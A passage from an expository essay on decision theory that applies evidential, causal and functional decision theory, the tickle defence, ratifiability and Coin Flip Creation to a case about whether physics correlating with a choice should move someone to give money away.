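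This reply makes the story coherent, but it doesn't save the argument that people should adopt EDT because its followers prosper, at least in this case. In Newcomb's problem, a teacher can make all her pupils rich by turning them into one-boxers before the predictor scans them, whereas in Coin Flip Creation no teaching can make any child richer. An evidentialist may accept this, since EDT is a theory about which act to choose, and the children who take one box do get the million.

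### Reading choices and writing them

*Alien Implant Newcomb's Smoking Lesion* examines the difference between predicting a choice and causing it. In its parable, scientists discover that people carry a device in the brain with a dial in one of two positions. People with the dial in the first position smoke and die of cancer, and those with it in the second do neither. The scientists cannot tell whether the device predicts people's choices or causes them. The parable concludes that this doesn't matter, because smokers die and abstainers live in either case, so you should not smoke.

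A critic in the comments thinks it matters a great deal whether the device predicts choices or determines them, and proposes a test in which everyone is persuaded to give up smoking. If the device predicts choices, it will have foreseen the persuasion and set every dial to the second position, so nobody will die. If it determines choices, the dials are already set, and the same people will die as before. In that case, either the persuasion must fail or some people will give up smoking and get cancer anyway.

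The author accepts the dilemma and takes the first option. Anyone you persuade had her dial in the second position all along. Someone who could talk people out of the choices their dials determine would be like a second being who reversed a Newcomb player's choice after the predictor had left, and nobody expects the correlation to hold in that case. The critic also calls a device that infallibly determines choices close to logically impossible. The author asks in return how strong the correlation must be before it becomes impossible, perhaps 51 percent or 99. That question has no good answer, and the cosmology case, where the influence is slight, is clearly possible.

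The critic and the author agree about more than it seems. At the moment of choice, abstaining is equally good evidence of health whether the device reads or writes, so an evidentialist should treat the two devices alike. But before a reading device takes its reading, a person can improve her prospects by becoming the sort of person who abstains. She can never do this with a writing device. The critic thinks this opportunity is what makes one-boxing sensible. The author replies that whether a person can become that sort of person is itself a fact about her, settled in advance like the position of a dial.

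The reply shows that nobody chooses her character from scratch, but the devices still differ, because only a reading device responds to what people are like. A theory of the cosmos can only act as a writing device. Someone who takes one box because the predictor responds to her can therefore keep her money in the cosmology case without contradicting herself, but someone who takes one box purely because of the correlation ought to give.

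### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short play, makes both ways of choosing look absurd. In it, Professor Causey, a causal theorist, keeps putting a finger into electrical outlets and getting painful shocks. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches. If it predicts a touch, it will shock the person who touches it and will deliver a slightly worse shock, remotely, to a person who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks nobody, and plays a pleasant melody if the person touches it anyway. Causey touches the outlets because touching is better whichever prediction was made. The scanners are so accurate that no one has ever heard the melody. Children, cats and first-year students leave the outlets alone and come to no harm. Elga compares the pattern with Ahmed's remark that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn.

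A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who aims a stun gun at her for her own good. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would shock Neutra today. It gave Neutra twenty shocks then if it predicted that Evidentia would refrain, and none if it predicted a shock.

| | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Shock Neutra today | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
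| Do not shock her | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Evidentia doesn't know what happened last week. She expects one shock in total if she fires and twenty if she refrains, so she prepares to fire. Neutra, who remembers last week, begs her not to and offers to tell her what happened. Evidentia covers her ears, because either answer would make her put the gun down, and that would be bad news about last week. Then an administrator announces that the device scanned Neutra by mistake, and that Evidentia is the possible victim. Evidentia hopes Neutra won't shock her, though she agrees that doing so would now be rational and kind.

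In the last scene, Neutra calls both professors irrational. They answer that the two situations differ only in superficial details, and that hardly any decision theorist condemns them both. Elga agrees with them. In each story, one act is better whatever the device predicted, and the other is better news. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory must explain why the opposite intuition is so tempting, as well as give an attractive account of their own.

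The chooser who gives her money away resembles Evidentia, because she accepts a sure loss that will do no good, for the sake of what it indicates about a settled fact. The chooser who keeps her money resembles Causey but has less to be embarrassed about, because passers-by who leave the outlets alone visibly do better than Causey, while no giver does better than the keepers around her. The evidentialist can point out that Evidentia's conduct looks worse because her victim is in the room and already knows the answer, whereas in the cosmology case there may be nobody who knows which theory is true.

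Elga also suggests that our intuitions mislead us because we don't fully believe the stories. We suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary outlets and that Evidentia's device is a smoke detector, and if the professors took those suspicions seriously enough, they should stop according to both decision theories. Disbelief may also affect our intuitions about the cosmology case. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a one in five chance that physics influences the choice as the story claims, and otherwise considers giving equally likely under both cosmological theories. The gap between P(one | give) and P(one | keep) then shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. With a stake of 20, the good news is worth 0.8 and giving costs 1, so even EDT recommends keeping the money. A reader who finds giving absurd may be responding to these probabilities rather than the ones in the story.

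Evidentialists can also keep EDT without concluding that Evidentia should fire the gun. If she could sense in herself whatever the device detected last week, firing would give her no further evidence about what the device did, and under EDT she should put the gun down.

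## The view that self-knowledge removes the correlation

The chooser in the cosmology case may be better placed than Evidentia. If a single universe makes people more inclined to give, she can ask herself whether she feels inclined to give before she decides. She will then already know whatever her inclination indicates about the cosmos when she chooses, so some evidentialists think she can follow EDT and still keep her money.

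Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a Newcomb player who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she has checked her finger, she can learn nothing more about the box from her choice.

### An urge she can feel

The figures of 0.6 and 0.4 are based on two brain states. The open-handed state is more likely in a single universe, and the guarded state is more likely in a multiverse. Suppose she feels an urge to give if she is open-handed but not if she is guarded.

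The urge screens off the theory from her choice, so EDT now uses the same probability of a single universe for both acts:

| | Probability of one universe | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels the urge | 0.7 | 13 | 14 |
| She feels no urge | 0.3 | 5 | 6 |

Keeping is now better by 1 unit in both rows, as it is under CDT, whereas EDT favoured giving by 3 units before she looked inward. She can still be pleased to find the urge in herself, since it is good news about the universe, but giving would provide no further evidence, so she has no reason to give up the unit.

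### Eells's argument

A causal theorist can simply stipulate that the chooser feels nothing. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person has a suitable signal anyway, in the form of her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a fact about these a *metatickle*. Applied to the cosmology case, the argument runs:

1. The theory correlates with her choice because it influences something in her.
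2. If she is rational, that influence reaches her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which one act seems best.
3. She believes this about herself.
4. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
5. Given those beliefs and desires, her choice is no further evidence about the theory.
6. So EDT uses the same probability of a single universe for both acts, and she should keep her money.

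Most of the dispute is about steps 2 and 4. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), which argues against Eells that CDT is not superfluous, lists step 2 first among the key ideas of the defence. Step 2 is that a rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. A person whose choices also depend on something else, or who is mistaken about herself, may still learn about the universe from what she does.

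### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of EDT, had a related idea, whose slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." He distinguished deciding on an act from performing it. An option is *ratifiable* if, assuming you will finally decide on it, performing it is at least as good by EDT's standards as performing any alternative.

Suppose all the evidence about the theory comes from the chooser's decision, and none from whether she manages to carry it out. Given that she decides to give, the probability of a single universe is 0.6 even if something stops her. Giving is then worth 11 and keeping 12, so giving is not ratifiable. Given that she decides to keep, keeping is still better than giving, by 8 to 7, so keeping is ratifiable.

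Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, points out that ratificationism revises EDT, whereas Eells was defending the theory as it stood. Under the revision, the chooser makes ratifiable decisions instead of choosing the act with the highest expected value. She doesn't have to know her own mind completely, because she needs only to suppose each decision in turn. The revision also avoids mentioning causes, which Jeffrey wanted to keep out of decision theory. Jeffrey endorsed ratificationism in 1981 but had given it up by 1983 because of a problem with slips between decision and act.

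### Influence through desires

Whether this defence helps the chooser depends on how the theory influences her choice. The defence works best if the influence is through her desires, because people can usually tell what they want. But they can't always tell exactly, and the defence needs more accuracy than one might expect.

Suppose her feelings are 90 percent reliable, meaning that she feels the urge nine times in ten when she is open-handed and one time in ten when she is guarded. If she feels it, her probability for a single universe should still be about 0.69 given that she gives and 0.60 given that she keeps, because giving is evidence that the feeling was accurate. Under EDT, giving is worth 12.7 and keeping is worth 12, so she gives. At 95 percent reliability, the gap between the two probabilities falls just below 0.05, and she keeps her money.

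Those figures are for a stake of 20, and her self-knowledge has to be more accurate if she cares more about the cosmos. With a stake of 2,000, keeping the money is the better choice under EDT only if she misreads herself less than about once in 2,100 times.

### Influence through beliefs

The theory might instead affect what she thinks. Perhaps people in a single universe are slightly more likely to believe that strangers need money badly. If she notices that she believes this, she can treat the belief as weak evidence of a single universe. Acting on it then gives her no new evidence.

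One might object that some beliefs are unconscious. Huttegger answers by citing the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who remarks that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she cannot access, and that if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about those beliefs. This reply may show that a chooser's deliberation draws on everything she believes, but it does less to address an influence on how she gets from her beliefs to a decision.

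Beliefs also differ from urges in that they change while she deliberates. One of these beliefs is her act credence, the probability she assigns to giving, though some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have one. As she comes to expect that she will give, she has more reason to think there is a single universe, and her expected values shift. Eells and Jeffrey assumed that by the end of this process her choice would no longer be evidence about the theory, but Brian Skyrms showed in 1982 that this need not happen.

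### Skyrms's objection

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which a person gradually raises her credence that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher value under EDT. He agreed with Eells that the correlation disappears as the person becomes certain what she will do. But he assumed that it fades smoothly and is strongest while she is undecided.

In the cosmology case, let *x* be the chooser's credence that she will give, and suppose the gap between P(one | give) and P(one | keep) is 0.8 × *x* × (1 − *x*). This illustrative formula makes the gap 0.2 when she is evenly undecided and zero when she is certain. With a stake of 20, EDT favours giving whenever the gap exceeds 0.05, which happens when *x* is between about 0.07 and 0.93.

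If she starts at 0.5, her credence in giving rises to 0.93, where the two acts are equally good. It stays there because a further rise would make keeping better and lower it again, while a fall would make giving better and raise it. So she remains nearly sure that she will give, and her choice is still evidence about the universe. Skyrms described the Newcomb player in the corresponding position as almost sure that one box is right but never free of "those nagging Eellsian doubts". If her credence in giving instead starts below 0.07, she ends up certain that she will keep the money.

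This undermines the claim that EDT and CDT agree. In a tie, EDT permits either act, whereas CDT forbids giving.

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, replied with a different model, in which a person's urgency to act makes her avoid indecision as deliberation continues. Huttegger thinks this concedes too much, because EDT doesn't take urgency into account, so Eells was in effect proposing a new decision theory. It is also unclear why urgency should lead a Newcomb player to take both boxes rather than one.

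Huttegger's own model keeps Skyrms's rule for how act credences move but changes the assumption about the correlation. In this model, the correlation fades as the person reflects, however sure or unsure she is about what she will do, and it does not return. The chooser at 0.93 then has no reason to stop thinking merely because the two acts are tied, since the remaining correlation is a sign that she has more to discover about herself. Suppose further reflection narrows the gap from 0.05 to 0.04. Giving now brings only 0.8 units of good news for a cost of 1, so her credence in giving falls until she is certain that she will keep her money.

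This can happen without the gap closing completely, as long as it becomes too small to outweigh the gift. But Huttegger accepts that deliberation sometimes cycles without revealing anything, and that some influences may be out of its reach. The reconciliation is guaranteed only for someone who acts with what Huttegger calls *integrity*, meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she considers correct. In effect, the model repairs Eells's argument for people who satisfy step 2, but it doesn't establish how many people do.

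A correlation can also disappear without leaving EDT and CDT in agreement. In an example from Sobel, someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He also believes that, whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes a message too fast for him to notice consciously, and that he will almost certainly go to the lobby only if the message makes him. Going is therefore excellent evidence of popcorn, so according to EDT he should go. As he comes to expect that he will go, he becomes confident that there is popcorn. By the end, his choice may give him no further evidence, but he has reasoned himself into a pointless trip. Sobel explains that this can happen because neither act dominates the other, so the right choice depends on how likely popcorn is. The chooser in the cosmology case can't make this mistake, because keeping her money is better whichever cosmological theory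 is true. Once the correlation has gone, she should keep it however confident she has become that there is a single universe.

### Slips between decision and movement

A theory could also influence the chooser after she has decided, by biasing the impulses that occasionally override a decision. She can't notice this influence while deliberating because it hasn't happened yet.

The online post *Is EDT correct* considers a case similar to the cosmology one, in which a law of physics affects both a person's decision to chew gum and the number of planets in the universe. It suggests that such a law could work through evolution, by shaping people's values and impulses, but that the correlation should vanish once the person takes into account what she knows about her own thinking. It then considers an agent who reaches a conclusion using EDT but sometimes ignores it and acts on impulse, so her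 behaviour can correlate with the laws of physics through those impulses. The post answers that she should regard herself as choosing only her conclusion, not what her body does afterwards.

Suppose the chooser carries out her decision 90 percent of the time and otherwise acts on impulse, giving with probability 0.7 in a single universe and 0.3 in a multiverse. Suppose also that her decision is not itself evidence about the theory. If she evaluates the decision rather than the act, the probability of a single universe is 0.5 whatever she decides, and deciding to keep saves her 0.9 units on average compared with deciding to give.

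If she evaluates the movement instead, the result reverses. If she has decided to keep, giving would mean that an impulse had overridden her decision, which raises the probability of a single universe to 0.7. Giving is then worth 13 and keeping about 9.8, so keeping is not ratifiable. If she has decided to give, giving is worth about 9.2 and keeping 6, so giving is ratifiable. Making impulses rarer doesn't change this, because a person who gives after deciding to keep must have acted on one.

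Jeffrey abandoned ratifiability because of a similar example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess, and whatever might stop one from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. Sobel doubts that this is realistic, because the things that defeat a firm decision are accidents like strokes, and nobody expects two prisoners to have strokes together. The idea is easier to believe in the cosmology case, because a theory of physics applies to every brain and so could easily bias everyone's slips in the same direction.

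An evidentialist who holds the chooser responsible for her decision, but not for a spasm that overrides it, excludes a correlation by choosing what to count as an option. This view of responsibility seems reasonable, but a causal theorist does something similar by treating the choice as an intervention.

### The rule she follows

Finally, the theory might influence which decision rule she uses. Suppose that a single universe produces more followers of EDT and a multiverse more followers of CDT, and that at first EDT's followers give their money and CDT's followers keep it. A follower of EDT who knows that she is one already has the good news, so giving would provide no further evidence, and EDT recommends that she keep her money. If all of EDT's followers reason this way, both groups behave alike, and their choices no longer reflect the theory's influence on their decision rules.

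This is one instance of a consistency problem. Suppose everyone who faces the choice follows EDT, has the same beliefs and desires, and makes no mistakes. They will all do the same calculation and, unless it ends in a tie, reach the same answer. The probability of giving must then be the same in a single universe as in a multiverse, so it can't be 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. EDT recommended giving because of a correlation that could not exist among such people.

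Sjölander formalizes this point for the smoking lesion. The model has one variable for a person's decision theory and another for her subjective model of the world, with arrows from both to her act. If she follows EDT or CDT, these two variables fully determine her act. A lesion that affects neither variable can therefore influence only people who follow some other rule or none. Sjölander also proves that if everyone followed EDT and had correct beliefs about the population, everyone would do the same thing, and that the same holds for CDT. But the framework allows arrows from the lesion to a person's beliefs and to her decision theory, so the lesion could still affect her act through either one.

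Sjölander also notes a slight circularity in EDT. Under the rule, a person should act on the average utility of people who in fact smoke, but who smokes depends on what people decide. Sjölander answers that each person has a belief about that average before she acts, and the facts may later match it. This works well in a mixed population, but if everyone follows EDT and abstains, there are no smokers whose average utility could match the belief.

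The cosmology case is still possible despite the consistency problem, because real people differ in their beliefs, desires and ways of deciding. But the problem raises doubt about the figures of 0.6 and 0.4. If the physics predicts how people in general behave, most of them will have acted on habit or feeling, so the prediction may not apply equally to someone who has worked through the expected values.

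### Robots that do not know what they want

The researcher Abram Demski considers the smoking lesion ill-posed for much the same reason, and has tried to construct a consistent version. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a "steelman" is the strongest form of an opponent's argument), a factory makes two kinds of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units from smoking, while the others lose 1 unit, the cost of buying something to smoke. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and all robots value being destroyed at −100.

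The robots know all this but don't know which kind they are. Each has one module that holds its beliefs and another that calculates the value of acts using those beliefs and the robot's real preferences. The first module can't observe the second, so a robot can learn its own preferences only from what it does. This blocks the tickle defence. The robots also occasionally try each act at random.

If smoke-lovers that follow EDT smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, and they would want to start choosing it. If they always smoked, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence that they were about to be destroyed, and they would want to stop. They settle at a rate where the bad news about being a smoke-lover exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking. If the other robots smoke 1 percent of the time, through random trials, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 percent of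 the time. Under CDT, they would smoke whenever they could and be 10 units better off each time, since the hunter comes for them whether or not they smoke. The example avoids the consistency problem because the correlation arises from the robots' own use of EDT.

Demski concedes that this is a bad way to design an agent, but thinks it is a fair model of one way in which people don't know their own values, and a realistic extrapolation of current AI systems.

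Treutlein, who devised Coin Flip Creation, replied that the same ignorance can also make CDT do worse than EDT. Suppose the robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoking still gives smoke-lovers 10 units, but later makes them so ill that they lose 100, unless the hunter destroys them first. The other robots never want to smoke. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and thinks it equally likely to be of either kind values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it doesn't smoke. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill, and smoking is worth 10. It therefore smokes and does better than the one that follows CDT.

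In Treutlein's view, both examples depend on an inconsistency in the calculation. The robot works out the probability of each outcome as if it didn't know its preferences, but then values the outcome using the preferences it has. If it also valued outcomes as if it didn't know its preferences, by averaging over the two sets, its act would not be evidence of which set it had, and the problem would disappear.

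Another participant in the discussion defended CDT's answer to Treutlein's example by comparing the example to a magic sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. Someone who can't tell whether she is good or evil, and thinks most people are evil, would be foolish to pick it up. A human might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword for good and infer that she is good, but the robots lack that kind of evidence. This defence of CDT seems fair given what the robot believes. It also makes the example less damaging to EDT, because it suggests that the problem comes from denying an agent information that its own calculation already uses.

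### Which versions of the cosmology case survive

If the true theory influences the chooser through an urge or opinion that she can identify accurately, then according to EDT she should keep her money, at least when the stake is modest. If the theory influences her through slips, what she should do according to EDT depends on whether she is evaluating her decision or her movement.

The correlation survives if the influence stays hidden until she chooses. She might be torn between two ways of deciding, and the physics might slightly affect which one she follows, so she learns which only by making up her mind. Or the physics might affect how much weight she gives a consideration at the last moment, without changing anything she could report beforehand. The original description allows for a hidden influence, which is at least as natural a reading of "slightly influences how her brain works"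 as a noticeable urge.

Such a chooser lacks integrity in Huttegger's sense, since she believes that something besides her reasons helps determine what she does. David Lewis thought the tickle defence succeeded for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare EDT and CDT at their best, and that CDT is also hard to follow because it requires people to identify all the relevant causal relationships.

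That is a good reply if the question is whether an ideal evidentialist would make bad choices, but it doesn't help someone who knows she isn't ideal and still has to decide whether to give her money away. If she cares enough about the number of universes, even a small influence she can't detect will make giving the right choice under EDT.

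## The view that dependence runs through the decision procedure

A follower of a logical decision theory keeps her money in the cosmology case, and she doesn't need accurate self-knowledge to justify doing so. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as an evidentialist would. She treats the two cases differently because the predictor's forecast depends on how she reasons, whereas the number of universes does not.

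In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both machines compute the same function. Suppose instead that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays *subjunctively depend* on the function, while the colours are merely correlated. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence.

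A decision procedure can also be thought of as a function that takes a person's beliefs and goals and returns an act. A predictor who has modelled a Newcomb player accurately has in effect already computed her function, so the forecast and the choice are like the two displays. The smoking case is different because a lesion that causes cancer does not compute anything about the smoker.

In 1969, Nozick asked one-boxers to say what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, answers with an example about chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum, and chewing gives some protection against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers and 99 percent of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. If a friend takes up gum, that is bad news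 because it suggests she has the gene, but she is right to chew because it lowers her risk either way. Yudkowsky's answer to Nozick is that resolving beforehand to take one box can get the box filled, whereas no resolution about gum can remove the gene.

### The two graphs

In functional decision theory (FDT), a person values an act by what would follow if her procedure returned it:

FDT(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s* | do(output = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

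This is the causal theorist's calculation with the intervention moved back a step, from the act to the output of the procedure. For Newcomb's problem, the graph is:

```
output of the procedure  →  choice  →  $1,000 taken or left
         ↓
predictor's forecast  →  money in the opaque box
```

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the probability of the million is 0.99 when an intervention sets the output to one box and 0.01 when it sets the output to both. The expected payoff is then $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

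In the cosmology case, no arrow leads from the output to the theory:

```
output of the procedure  →  choice  →  money kept or lost
                              ↑
which theory is true  →  state of the brain
         ↓
number of universes, and how much suffering they hold
```

The probability of a single universe therefore stays at 0.5 whatever the output. If the output always settles what she does, FDT values giving at 9 and keeping at 10, as CDT does. But then the brain state has no influence on her choice and the theory can't make her more or less likely to give, which seems to remove the feature that made the case interesting.

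### Murder Lesion

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) face the same difficulty in Murder Lesion, a case they take from the philosopher James Joyce. You are aiming a gun at a despot and care only about your country's welfare. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and those who shoot always miss. Only one in ten people without it shoot, and those who do always hit. Killing the despot is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0.

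Under EDT, shooting is evidence of the lesion. Two thirds of those who shoot have it, so shooting is worth about −17. With the lesion's initial probability of 0.2, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

Soares and Levinstein argue that a follower of FDT would contradict herself if she drew an arrow from the lesion to the output of her procedure. A function's output for given inputs is a mathematical fact, which no lesion can alter. So if the lesion influences the act, the act must depend on something besides the output. In their version, people with and without the lesion have different automatic tendencies, which determine the act with probability *y*. The rest of the time, people do whatever FDT recommends. An output of "shoot" then adds 2 × (1 − *y*) in expectation, so FDT recommends shooting.

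The cosmology case can be repaired in the same way. Suppose an automatic impulse overrides the chooser's decision procedure one time in five, and when it does, she gives with probability 0.7 in a single universe and 0.3 in a multiverse. If her procedure returns "keep", she still gives 14 percent of the time in a single universe and 6 percent in a multiverse, so the theory does influence her action. She expects 9.9 units if the procedure returns "keep" and 9.1 if it returns "give". The difference of 0.8 is the 1 unit she saves by keeping, multiplied by the 80 percent chance that her procedure determines her action.

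This version assumes that the procedure controls the choice equally often under both theories. Murder Lesion needs the corresponding assumption. If FDT controlled 80 percent of the people with the lesion and only 50 percent of the others, an output of "shoot" would add 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = −0.8, so not shooting would be better. Soares and Levinstein accept that filling in the story differently can change the solution. The answer in the cosmology case is less sensitive to how often the procedure is in control. Keeping is better under both theories, so an output of "keep" saves money whenever it has any effect.

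The argument still has a gap. Physics can influence which function a brain computes and which inputs it gets, even though it can't change what a given function returns for given inputs. A chooser may not know exactly what procedure she follows. If she learns that it returns "give", she has some evidence that it is the sort of procedure that a single universe tends to produce, so the output is not independent of the theory given her evidence. FDT still recommends keeping, because she intervenes on the output instead of treating it as evidence. But intervening means cutting an arrow, as the causal theorist does, and an evidentialist will object to it for the same reasons.

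### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Timeless decision theory adds nodes for abstract computations to an ordinary causal graph and represents the chooser's decision as the output of one of them. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also has her choose a policy that specifies an act for each observation she might make, and evaluate it as though she had not yet made any. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a successor to timeless decision theory and a generalisation of updateless decision theory.

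The difference matters when a chooser sees something relevant before she acts. In the cosmology case she doesn't, so on the usual reading all three theories recommend keeping. Being updateless requires more of her, though, because the theory makes sense only if her earlier self can foresee all possible situations, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. Someone who had never heard of a multiverse before her research had no policy for discovering that one might exist.

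A more serious doubt is whether updateless theory belongs with FDT at all. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify theories by two features. One is whether the chooser conditions on her decision, intervenes on it in a causal graph, or intervenes on it in a graph that includes logical links. The other is whether she updates on her observations. An *updateless EDT* conditions on her decision rule without updating. If the true cosmology correlates with people's decision rules as it does with their choices, the theories compare as follows:

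| | What she does in the calculation | Newcomb's problem | Cosmology case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act | One box | Give |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the decision rule | One box | Give |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act | Both boxes | Keep |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule, with logical links | One box | Keep |

Dai intended updateless decision theory to be evidential, but it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion. MacDermott and colleagues find the comparison hard to settle because neither Dai's theory nor FDT has a full formal definition. They prefer to treat Dai's theory as logical-causal, like FDT.

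What the chooser should do may depend on how the theory is classified. If she conditions on "this particular function returns *give*", and she knows which function she is running, she learns a mathematical fact but nothing about physics, so she can be an evidentialist and keep her money. But MacDermott and colleagues doubt that an evidentialist can separate the function from the person, because evidence about what she decides is also evidence about what agents like her decide. If they are right and the theory is evidential, it should recommend giving.

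Proponents of FDT give examples meant to show that conditioning on the action is a mistake. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that is nearly certain to act badly and will take the best action only if cosmic rays have hit it. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay a lot for a reset, so conditioning can make the best action look worse than the alternative. This is close to the cosmology case, because a physical event influences the choice and the choice is evidence of the event.

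Soares and Levinstein prefer a blackmail example, because the tickle defence doesn't apply to it. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her only in two situations: when there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or when there are termites and she won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this. EDT recommends paying, since paying means there are no termites. FDT recommends refusing, because a disposition to pay doesn't make termites less likely and only means that she gets the letter, and loses $1,000, when her house has no termites.

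The blackmail example supports FDT less in the cosmology case than it might seem to. A follower of updateless EDT would also refuse to pay, because before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites. The example counts against conditioning on the act after reading the letter. The cosmology case has no letter, and the policy itself may be evidence about the universe.

### What Coin Flip Creation shows

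In Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem, Omega flips a coin to decide both how to build you and what to put in the box. The problem challenges the logical theories because Treutlein expected their followers to take both boxes, since a coin doesn't compute anyone's decision procedure.

A published reply defending FDT argues that this is not a decision problem. If the coin landed heads, Omega turned you into a one-boxer, and you no longer follow FDT. If it landed tails, the box is empty and taking both boxes is right, since $1,000 is better than nothing. The coin has settled everything, so it makes no sense to ask which procedure you would like to have. In Newcomb's problem, your act may be determined, but what you get still depends on your procedure.

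The reply works against the version with perfect control. It works less well if Omega succeeds only 90 percent of the time, because some followers of FDT then survive whichever way the coin lands and have a real choice. For them, FDT values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, while EDT still favours one box. Treutlein's question about which act is better then applies again, as it does in the cosmology case, where the influence is slight.

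Other participants thought that updateless theory would take one box. One argued that in this set-up you can prove that if you take one box, it contains the million, which is enough for a proof-based version of the theory to take one box. Another argued that an algorithm that takes one box can't exist in a tails world, since Omega would have put a different agent there, so by taking one box the algorithm in a sense settles which world it is in. Treutlein suspected that a theory using this kind of reasoning would turn into updateless EDT.

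Even this reasoning doesn't support giving the money away. The player wants the million for herself, so she cares which world she is in. Both participants thought an altruist could be indifferent, and the chooser in the cosmology case is like the altruist because she cares about how many universes there are. Suppose physics fixed the choice completely, so that everyone gave the money away in a single universe and kept it in a multiverse. Before she learns anything, the prospect is then worth 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × 0 = 9.5, whichever world her algorithm is in. If physics' influence is weaker and her algorithm has some control, keeping the money is better.

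### Schwarz's objections

According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the online rationalist community take FDT very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not. Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, gives several reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. Functional decision theory (FDT) says to refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

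The best answer, which a commenter gave in 2022, is that FDT's recommendation depends on the size of the demand and the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose ruin would cost you $100,000, people who pay always face blackmail, and people who refuse face it only by mistake. Refusing is then the better policy only if the blackmailer makes such a mistake less than once in 100,000 times. Schwarz's example therefore requires an extraordinarily reliable blackmailer. Schwarz replies that such a blackmailer is possible and that paying would still be right. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

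Another example is closer to the cosmology case because it concerns a settled fact. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So, according to Schwarz, FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a worse life than a follower of CDT.

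Defenders answer that the story is inconsistent. The father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz responds that the man only needs some reason to *believe* that his father was in the same position. That seems enough to make the problem coherent, though how FDT would handle it depends on exactly what he believes. If Schwarz is right about the verdict, a follower of FDT will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of a fact that was settled long ago. She avoids this in the cosmology case only because the number of universes was settled without anyone running her procedure.

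### Supposing that a fixed procedure returned something else

To compare giving with keeping, a follower of FDT has to ask what would be true if her procedure returned "give". If it actually returns "keep", this is like asking what would be true if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Philosophers call such questions counterpossible, and no one has a satisfactory general account of how to answer them.

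Schwarz explains why this is hard. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT's suppositions worked the same way, a different output would imply both that the box was full and that it was empty. The chooser's probabilities would also stop obeying the usual rules, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear how much to hold fixed, such as whether the procedure would still have returned the same outputs in other problems.

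Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures before knowing whether they are true, and that FDT needs answers only to limited questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. This reply is of some help to a chooser who is still deliberating, but it helps less once she has worked out what her procedure returns, because to consider any other output she must suppose something she knows to be false.

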